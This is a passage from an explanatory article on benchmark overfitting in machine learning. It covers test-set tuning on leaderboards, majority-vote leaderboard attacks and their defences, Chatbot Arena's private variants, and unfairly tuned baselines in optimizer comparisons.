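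Only two of the seven failures involved test-tuning. Four models failed because the code was unavailable or wouldn't run, and the auditors deliberately didn't ask the developers for help. A fifth, MiniMol, failed because of contamination, since its pretraining data included molecules that matched test molecules. The other two, GradientBoost and XGBoost, came from the same developer and had a bug that caused accidental test-tuning. Before tuning, the program split the whole dataset again at random, so some official test molecules ended up in the validation set. After the auditors fixed this, GradientBoost fell from first to third place on its leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth.

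To see how much deliberate tuning on the test set could raise a model's leaderboard ranking, Koleiev and colleagues built two versions of a decision-tree model. Each used one search to choose the chemical features and a Bayesian search to choose the hyperparameters. One version ran these searches on the training data and the other ran them on the test data. The version tuned on the training data reached the top three on two of the 22 leaderboards, while the version tuned on the test data did so on ten and ranked first on five of them.

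| Property | Measure | Honest version | Rank | Test-tuned version | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | AUROC | 0.860 | 16 | 0.942 | 2 |
| Clearance by liver microsomes | Rank correlation | 0.554 | 14 | 0.631 | 1 |
| Mutation risk (Ames test) | AUROC | 0.842 | 10 | 0.872 | 1 |
| Bioavailability | AUROC | 0.674 | 21 | 0.715 | 21 |
| Distribution in the body | Rank correlation | 0.495 | 11 | 0.491 | 13 |

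(Higher is better for both measures.)

These jumps are much larger than those in the 36,000-model experiment, where no network climbed more than two places. Several differences could explain this. The leaderboards have more entries, often with very similar scores, so a small gain can move a model past many others. The searches used earlier results to guide later trials and could change the input features as well as the hyperparameters. The audit also compared one model tuned on the test set with rivals that may mostly have been tuned without it, and Fregonara and colleagues found that the ranking becomes unreliable in that situation too. The audit doesn't report how much each difference contributed.

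The test-tuned model reached the top three on ten leaderboards, compared with 17 for MapLight, one of the models that passed the audit. Koleiev and colleagues think this makes it unlikely that MapLight owes its position to test-tuning, especially since it uses the same chemical features for all 22 properties. Its developers haven't explained how they chose those features, though, so test scores may have influenced the choice.

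The auditors, whose affiliations include the drug-discovery company Receptor.AI, call their own honest model "properly developed and fairly evaluated", but test results influenced it too. On each leaderboard, they compared three versions of the model, from before, between and after the two searches, and counted the best rank. They also skipped hyperparameter tuning wherever the model already had a top rank. Both choices make the honest version look slightly better than it should. They also counted the best of three ranks for the test-tuned version, so the contrast between two leaderboards and ten is probably still a fair indication of the effect.

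Koleiev and colleagues recommend hiding the test labels and having developers submit their models instead of their results. The history of GLUE suggests that hiding the labels is not enough by itself, because researchers can still tune on the public validation set and publish that score.

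## One test set used by many researchers for years

CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, but more than 15,000 published papers report results on it, according to a count cited in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Even a researcher who scores a single model once makes choices influenced by those images, because the network design, optimizer and learning-rate schedule usually come from earlier papers that reported good scores on them.

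Adaptive overfitting means fitting to a held-out set by using earlier scores on it to decide what to try next. In theory, this can inflate scores far more than choosing the best of many independent trials. Researchers who looked for the effect on older image benchmarks and competitions found that it was small, but the evidence from language-model leaderboards is less reassuring.

### A 60% score from random guesses

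Suppose a test has 10,000 examples in two classes. The labels are secret, but a website reports the accuracy of any list of labels that someone submits. A person who has never looked at the examples can do the following:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random labels. Each scores about 50%, give or take half a point.
2. Invert every list that scored below 50%, swapping each label for the other one. A list that scored 49.6% then scores 50.4%.
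3. Take a majority vote of the 1,000 lists on each example, and submit the result.

The final list scores about 60%, although its author knows nothing about the problem. On fresh examples, the same method of guessing would score 50%.

After the inversions, the lists have an average accuracy of 50.4%. On any one example, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are therefore expected to be correct. That number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, so an average surplus of 4 votes gives a correct majority about 60% of the time. For $k$ lists and $n$ test examples, with $k$ well below $n$, the accuracy is roughly

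$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

Four times as many submissions double the gain. Picking the best single list gains much less, because its expected score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $k$:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

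Each score gives a faint clue about the secret labels, and the vote combines these clues. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a version that discards the lists scoring below 50% instead of inverting them. That version would reach about 57% here. They tried it on a simulated competition with 12,000 secret labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score became badly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. Rounding the published scores stops the attack only if the rounding is very coarse. With 10,000 examples, it would have to change the scores by more than about one percentage point.

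### Why many classes help

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, extended the analysis to tests with $m$ classes. They proved that someone who starts with no knowledge of the labels can gain at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{nm}}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, as long as $k$ is below roughly $n/m$. With ten classes instead of two, the same gain takes at least about five times as many submissions. Their own attack, a vote that gives more weight to lists with better scores, does worse than this limit when there are many classes. They suspect that no attack that labels each example separately can do better.

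A real attacker would usually start with a decent model, which narrows down the possible labels. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which has 50,000 evaluation images and 1,000 classes, using a standard model with about 75% accuracy. Using the model's class scores as prior information about every image helped only a little. Restricting the attack to the images where the model was least confident helped somewhat more. Limiting the possible labels for each image to the model's top few guesses worked best. With two guesses, the 1,000-class problem becomes close to a two-class one.

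After 5,000 submissions, the best attack had inflated accuracy by about 3 points. The simple majority vote gains 10 points on a two-class test with the same ratio of submissions to examples. Feldman and colleagues also think a researcher is unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

### The reusable holdout

One defence is to restrict what people can learn from each use of the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call their version Thresholdout. It works like this:

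1. The analyst trains models on the training set in any way they like.
2. To check a model, the analyst sends it to a program that alone has access to the holdout set.
3. The program measures the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
4. If the two are close, the program replies only that they agree.
5. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program replies with the holdout accuracy plus some random noise.

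(One sentence in the paper's introduction has the program add the noise to the training accuracy. This looks like a slip, because the analyst already knows that number.)

With a threshold of 2 points, if a model scores 91.0% on the training set and 90.2% on the holdout set, the analyst learns only that the scores agree. If it scores 97.0% and 90.2%, the analyst might see a holdout score of 90.5%. This reveals the overfitting, but the last few tenths of a point are too unreliable to give clues about individual labels.

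The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's personal data. A randomised program $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set of outputs $O$,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(S') \in O]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, changing one example can raise the probability of any reply by at most about 3%, so the replies can't reveal much about any single example's label. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that when a program of this kind uses $n$ examples to choose a model, the chance that the model's accuracy on those examples differs from its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $6e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 10,000 examples, this chance is at most about 0.07%.

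The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size $n$ of the holdout set, as long as the analyst's models overfit the training set no more than about $n^2$ times. In an experiment on artificial data, a classifier overfitted an ordinary holdout set after repeated use but did not overfit one accessed through Thresholdout.

This method does not suit deep networks well, because they often fit nearly all their training examples. Their training and holdout accuracies therefore differ almost every time, and the program can rarely give the uninformative reply. An organiser could instead compare holdout accuracy with accuracy on a separate validation set, although heavy tuning on that set would eventually make those two accuracies differ as well.

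### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler defence for competitions, where a leaderboard needs to show only each team's best result so far. Their method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a fixed step. It also rounds the published score to a multiple of that step. With a step of 1 point, a team might see:

| Submission | Score on the test set | Published score |
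|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 81% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 81% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 82% |

The team can't tell whether its fourth submission scored 81.9% or 40%. This makes the majority-vote attack nearly useless. Among 1,000 random lists, a few will score above 51%, and the first of them will usually raise the published score from 50% to 51%. The next rise requires a list above 52%, and there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 1,000 lists will score that high. Instead of 1,000 scores, the attacker learns only that one or two lists are slightly better than average.

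The proof relies on counting, like the guarantee that Bertran and colleagues gave for their coding agents. With a 1-point step, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, which limits how many different sequences of replies a team can receive. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the published best score is at most about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the Ladder's error limit takes eight times as many test examples, while an ideal method would need four times as many. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the factor of eight to about 5.7 by adding randomness.

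Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also made a version that calculates it for each submission. It compares the new model with the previous best on every example and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. If the two models get different results on 5% of 10,000 examples, the required improvement is about 0.22 percentage points.

They tested this version on 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle. The resulting rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's own, with only a few swaps in the top ten. After correction for multiple tests, only two of the submissions ranked second to tenth differed significantly from the one in first place. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when it isn't needed.

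Neither defence quickly replaced the ordinary leaderboard. In 2019, Feldman and colleagues wrote that benchmarks and competitions still widely used the standard method, and that it would probably be much less useful if the worst case were typical.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

The most direct way to look for adaptive overfitting is to collect new test data in the same way as the old and score existing models on both. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Fregonara and colleagues later used one of the new sets, CIFAR-10.1, in their test-tuning experiment.

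Models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. If years of adaptive overfitting had produced the progress on the original tests, the top models should have lost their lead on the new images. Accuracy dropped for every model, which suggests that the new images were harder, even though the researchers had tried to match the original procedure.

Collecting new data is laborious, and two image benchmarks are a small sample. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied many more test sets by using Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test examples into a public part and a private part without telling contestants which is which. Contestants see only their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. The difference between a submission's two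 scores therefore estimates how much it has overfitted the public part.

The study covered 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but one of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the public and private scores of all submissions matched closely. The organisers of the exception confirmed that its test data had not been split purely at random. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. A majority-vote attack with that many submissions on a two-class test of that size would inflate the score by about 12 points. In the actual competition, public and private accuracy stayed close even among the top 10% of submissions.

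Two of the four largest competitions did show a gap of about 1 point among their top submissions. In one the public scores were too high, but in the other they were too low, which overfitting can't explain. Two smaller competitions had larger gaps. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 test examples from just seven people.

Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of adaptive overfitting in a more sensitive analysis, in which they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. In the four largest competitions, unusually large gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which had the least chance to adapt. Some of this may come from similar models making the same errors. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant,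 and typical effects were below 1 point of accuracy.

Kaggle may be a favourable case, however. Contestants know that the private score decides the prize, so they have a reason not to trust small public gains. Kaggle also limits how often they can submit. Researchers who publish results on a fixed benchmark have no private score to worry about, and they may use the same benchmark for many years.

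### Why the damage was small

One explanation for ImageNet, from Feldman and colleagues, is that its 1,000 classes make overfitting harder. That can't explain the good results in competitions with few classes. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often behave as if they were using the Ladder. A researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the old one learns very little about the test set from each score.

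The similarity between models that Mania and colleagues measured also helps. Another reason is that people don't submit random labels. A change to the network that raises its score on 10,000 test images usually does so by making the network better at recognising images, whereas a majority vote over random labels can raise the score without any such improvement. These explanations can all be true, and none of the studies measured how much each one contributes.

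### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both defences and the Kaggle study, argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, because accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while rankings often do. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

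The stable ranking is good evidence that broad differences between networks are real. It is much weaker evidence that a lead of a few tenths of a point is real, since two models that close could swap places on any new sample. Even when the ranking is stable, the score can still be a poor estimate of how many errors a network will make.

Hardt thinks the argument is weaker for language models. In his ImageNet examples, every network trained on the same images. Language models train on different collections of web text, so a worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Many leaderboards also combine results from several tasks into one ranking, and on some leaderboards, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally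 broken" but can be fixed.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when the benchmarks are meant to measure similar skills. They propose training every model on the same examples from the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. This makes the rankings agree more, but it measures a model's potential after extra training. Someone who wants to use a model as released still needs to know how it performs without that training.

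A small lead on a leaderboard may be due to chance even without hidden tuning. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores from six tests. Only three of the leads were statistically significant, and the typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error.

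Yang and Chen then asked how many variants a developer could have secretly tested with each significant lead still remaining significant. The answer depends on how similar the variants' scores are. In their examples, choosing the best of 27 related variants had the same effect as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. The third-placed model's lead would no longer be significant if its developer had tried three or more variants. Outsiders can rarely find out how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were.

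### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard with no fixed test set. Visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, under which model A beats model B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores. A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 means winning 64%.

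Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. They identified models by sampling battles from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic groups had none. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

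To test the effect, Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The published error margins imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. Even so, a developer could gain several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably a real difference in how much voters liked the answers.

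The simulation in the same study is harder to interpret. The study's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique, objects that the simulation draws scores from a normal distribution, so the result depends entirely on the assumed spread. The critique's own simulation of 50 identical submissions found negligible differences, with an effect about ten times smaller than the study claimed.

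The formula for the best of several scores shows why the two sides disagree. For the best of 10 variants to gain 100 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 65 points. For the best of 20 to gain 50 points, the standard deviation must be about 27 points. Sampling noise alone was about 11 points in Cohere's experiment, which would give the best of 27 identical variants an advantage of about 21 points. With enough votes to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points, that advantage would be only 5 points. Gains of 50 or 100 points therefore require variants that truly differ, and much of such a gain is a real improvement in winning votes on the Arena, though not necessarily in anything else.

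LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that all developers may test several variants, within the system's limits. The company, now called Arena, also argues that selection bias soon disappears because a published model keeps receiving new votes. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. In an earlier reply, it stressed that it publishes scores only for released models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that this reply avoids the main complaint, because developers can still pick the variant with the best score and keep the others secret.

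New votes can remove the bias that luck adds to a model's score, much as a fresh test set would, but 2,000 may not be enough. If the model had 2,000 votes before release and those still count, 2,000 more remove only half the bias, and 18,000 more would leave a tenth of it. If a variant was chosen because it suits visitors' tastes, new votes from the same kind of visitors can't correct for that.

Developers can also adapt to those tastes by training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Collecting more votes from the same visitors would not have revealed that the model had improved mainly at one kind of conversation.

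The company has since tightened its rules. The policy Arena (2026) updated in April requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested before launch is identical to the one they plan to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

### Hidden questions and saturated tests

Keeping test labels secret prevents people from training on them, but it doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting. The majority-vote attack requires only scores, so Kaggle contestants could have used it without seeing any labels. Limiting the number of submissions helps much more. At two a day, submitting the 1,000 random lists would take well over a year. A private test set that nobody scores against until the end gives stronger protection, but only once, because researchers can use its scores to guide later work as soon as they are public.

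Test questions for commercial language models are harder to keep secret, because the organiser usually has to send them to the developer's own servers. According to Singh and colleagues, developers who provide their models to Chatbot Arena this way can collect every prompt that visitors send to those models. A developer could collect questions from a supposedly hidden test in the same way.

Saturation can make a benchmark useless even if nobody has overfitted it. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 97% and 98% on a test with 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, as large as the difference itself. On 500 new questions of the same difficulty, the models would still score about 97% and 98%. An overfitted model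 would score lower on the new questions, perhaps 91% after 97% on the old ones.

Hiding the questions has no effect on saturation. Several thousand more questions of the same kind could distinguish a model that scores 97% from one that scores 98%, but only harder questions would leave the next models much room to improve.

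## Comparing methods that were tuned unequally

A new method can beat an old one because its inventors tuned it carefully and left the old one, the baseline, at copied or default settings. Crediting the method with the improvement is then a mistake, because the improvement came from the hyperparameter search. A clean test set cannot reveal this mistake, since the new method's model is more accurate and would stay ahead on any amount of fresh data.

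### Fifty trials against three

Suppose the true accuracy of a randomly drawn configuration follows the same normal distribution for two methods, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 point. A team runs 50 trials of its own method and three of the baseline, and has enough validation data to identify the best configuration of each. On average, the best of 50 draws lies 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and the best of three lies 0.85 above it, so the team's method averages 92.2% and the baseline 90.8%.

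Each of the 53 configurations is equally likely to be the best, so the team's method wins with probability 50/53, or 94%, whether or not the scores are normally distributed. This lead persists on new data, unlike the unfair lead a team gets when it alone tunes on the test set. A larger test set or more seeds would only make the 1.4-point lead look more certain. Removing it requires another 47 trials of the baseline.

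### Older networks catch up

The LSTM is a network design from 1997 that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. By 2017, two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS (which an automated search had produced), had better published results as language models. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned all three designs, giving each the same number of weights, in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). A Bayesian tuner adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting. The tuner ran until the scores stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

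The table gives test perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates for the next word at each step, so lower is better. The published models had 24 to 28 million weights, and the retuned ones had 24 million.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
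| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

After retuning, the LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues judged from repeated runs that a difference of 1.0 was reliable, so the LSTM's lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is real but small. The highway network gained much less from retuning than the LSTM did, probably because its inventors had already tuned it more. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the highway network were practically equal, though training there was much shorter than in the original highway-network work.

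In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues ran a similar comparison of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained seven versions with 100 random configurations each on four datasets. They concluded that most versions can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beats one of the original versions from 2014.

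The study is better evidence that rankings depend on the dataset and the tuning budget than that the methods are equally good. On photographs of celebrities, each method's best configuration scored between 30.0 and 65.6 on a measure where lower is better, and the 2014 version scored 55.0. One newer version, WGAN, had a better average than the 2014 version on all four datasets, although on one the difference was only 0.1. Configurations for all the methods were also chosen by comparison with test images.

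### Optimizer rankings that reversed

For optimizers, there is a mathematical reason to distrust some published rankings. Adam changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square. The constant $\epsilon$ is there to prevent division by zero, and most people leave it at $10^{-8}$. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator is nearly constant, and Adam takes the same steps as momentum, an older optimizer that simply follows the running average. Momentum can in turn imitate plain gradient descent. A perfectly tuned Adam therefore can't do worse than either of them.

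Yet Wilson and colleagues had reported in 2017 that Adam did worse than gradient descent on every task they tried. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reran one of those experiments with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, as Wilson and colleagues had, Adam again had a higher test error. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers they compared had nearly the same error.

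They also repeated part of DeepOBS, a 2019 benchmark that tuned only the learning rate. On a small language model trained on *War and Peace*, gradient descent was slightly ahead of Adam and momentum. Tuning all the optimizers' hyperparameters put Adam first, momentum second and gradient descent last.

The best value of $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On ImageNet, a close relative of Adam did best with $\epsilon = 9{,}475$, a value few people would think to try. Choi and colleagues ran between 10 and 100 trials per optimizer, depending on the task. With only three trials, an extra hyperparameter with such a wide range could easily do more harm than good, so the mathematical argument is little help in choosing an optimizer on a small tuning budget.

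### Claimed speed-ups in language-model training

The same problem has come up with language models, where the baseline is AdamW. Inventors of newer optimizers have typically claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives, tuning each with the same one-at-a-time sweep they used for AdamW. They defined the speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the other optimizer used.

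No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of rescaling each weight's step separately. Muon, for example, evens out the strength of each update across the matrix's directions. The speedup from these optimizers fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's (67.0% against 67.2%).

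Much of the difference from earlier claims came from the baseline. Several groups had compared their optimizers with the AdamW recipe from GPT-3, which trains up to twice as fast when only its learning rate is changed. Tuning the baseline's learning rate can therefore account for an entire claimed twofold speed-up.

Small errors in tuning matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the calculation. If the loss $L$ is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the compute, then for small changes

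$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Estimates of $\alpha$ for language models go as low as 0.05. At that value, a baseline whose loss is 2% too high appears to need about 40% more compute, which is as large as the best speed-up Wen and colleagues found.

Benchmarks still disagree even when the optimizers are carefully tuned. In the study by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, AdEMAMix and MARS, two modifications of AdamW, performed best, not Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this partly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, which favour optimizers that average out noise, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. For their larger models, Semenov and colleagues also reused learning rates from smaller ones, and these were well below the values that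 Wen and colleagues found best at a similar size.

Qiu and colleagues dispute the claim that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used an extended form of muP to set the learning rates of larger models and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. The matrix-based optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speed-up at the largest size fell below 1.1. Wen and colleagues had decided that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning as models grew, so an unsuitable weight decay may explain their result. However, the 1.4 figure excludes the optimizer's own computation.

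The follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also points to weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW, while a modified version that holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed instead of using weight decay was 20% to 30% faster. Here too, the inventors were testing their own method. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, the modified version and a tuned version of ordinary Muon both needed 3,325 steps to reach the target range, although the modified version's final loss was very slightly lower.

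The largest comparison comes from the chip company Nvidia. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters. Tuning each optimizer at that size would have taken too much compute, so they scaled Muon's updates to the same average size as AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon also averaged higher on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

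A learning rate borrowed from AdamW probably doesn't favour Muon, which makes Muon's lower loss more convincing. But the Muon run also used batches twice as large and increased the batch size gradually, so the optimizer wasn't the only difference. In 2025, Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Nvidia's results are evidence against that, at least for the very large batches it uses.

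Muon's advantage is therefore probably real, but well short of a factor of two. Tuning AdamW further can bring a similar gain, such as the 1.32-fold speed-up that Mlodozeniec and colleagues got from component-level settings. No experiment can show that a baseline is fully tuned, because there is always another hyperparameter to tune separately.

### The person doing the tuning

Two people with the same network and computer can also get very different results. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune a small image classifier. Eight had no experience of deep learning, 12 had less than nine months and 11 had more. Each had up to two hours to adjust 15 hyperparameters. Four of the hyperparameters, including the optimizer and the number of epochs, had no preset value, and the other 11 started at common defaults. The participants saw each trial's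 validation accuracy and could stop unpromising runs early. They knew the number of images and classes, but not which dataset or network they were using.

Everyone used the same type of chip and the same random seed. The researchers then trained each person's final configuration ten times and measured its accuracy on 500 test images. More experienced people tended to get higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.60 with months of experience), and they needed fewer trials. Novices more often said they were guessing and changed the optional settings straight away, whereas most of the others began from the defaults. Everyone who began from the defaults ended above 50% accuracy. Even among the most experienced group, accuracy differed by as much as 5 points, which is larger than the improvements reported in many papers.

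With 31 people and one task, the correlation is only a rough estimate. The comparison of the three groups used Levene's test, which checks for differences in spread rather than in average accuracy, so it adds little evidence that experience helps. A comparison with random search would have been useful but is missing. The participants tried about 15 configurations each, and their final choices averaged 55.9% accuracy. A separate sample of 320 random configurations averaged 41.8%, with a standard deviation of 24 points, so the best of 15 random draws might well have beaten many of the participants.

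Anand and colleagues sensibly recommend tuning the baseline with as much effort as the new method, but effort is hard to measure.

### What counts as equal

The easiest way to equalize tuning is to give each method the same number of trials. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave Muon and AdamW 23 configurations each on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. They point out that equal counts don't mean equal coverage of the search space. If a fifth of one method's space gives good results but only a twentieth of another's does, ten random trials will find a good configuration 89% of the time for the first method and 40% for the second. Lucic and colleagues consider such a disadvantage fair, since people who use the method face the same difficulty. It is less fair if the goal is to learn what the method can achieve after a thorough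 search.

A comparison at equal computing time partly measures the quality of the software. When both optimizers processed the same amount of data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 of the paired runs by Akhtar and colleagues. When both had the same time, Muon still led on the image tasks, where its advantage per example was larger, but AdamW was ahead on the language models because the Muon code processed data less than half as fast. Better software would change the language-model result, since Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the extra time per step for matrix-based optimizers such as Muon to under 10%. Akhtar and colleagues also chose every configuration for its performance at equal data, so neither optimizer had been tuned for the comparison by time.

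Using the same search space for both methods can be the least fair option. In those experiments, Muon's best learning rate was 0.01 on every task, while AdamW's was between 0.0003 and 0.001. A shared range from 0.0001 to 0.003 would include AdamW's best values but not Muon's. The same problem arises with weight decay, where Wen and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion.

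Choi and colleagues therefore gave each optimizer its own search space. They chose the ranges from preliminary runs and sometimes had to try again when a range worked poorly. They acknowledge that this work is hard to quantify, because the first guesses depend on years of experience with similar models.

It may be impossible to tune a new method and its baseline with equal expertise. The new method's inventors usually know it better than they know the baseline. An outside expert may have the opposite problem, having tuned AdamW hundreds of times but never used an optimizer that came out last month.

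### Plotting the score against the budget

Instead of choosing one tuning budget, researchers can show how good each method is expected to be after any number of trials. This doesn't require a new search for every budget. Suppose someone has already run $N$ random trials and sorted their scores from worst to best, $s_1 \le \dots \le s_N$. If they draw $k$ of these scores at random, allowing repeats, the chance that all of them are among the lowest $i$ is $(i/N)^k$. The expected best score is therefore

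$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

For example, suppose five trials of method A scored 88, 89, 90, 90 and 91, and five trials of method B scored 70, 80, 88, 92 and 94:

| Trials $k$ | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6 | 84.8 |
| 2 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| 3 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| 5 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

Method A is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and method B for anyone who can run more. A table with only the best scores, 91 and 94, would not show this. It also would not show that method A with five trials beats method B with two, which is how an unequal comparison can mislead.

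Lucic and colleagues drew curves of this kind for GANs by resampling their 100 trials of each version. A worse version with a large budget could beat a better one with a small budget, and at small budgets the results varied too much to tell the versions apart.

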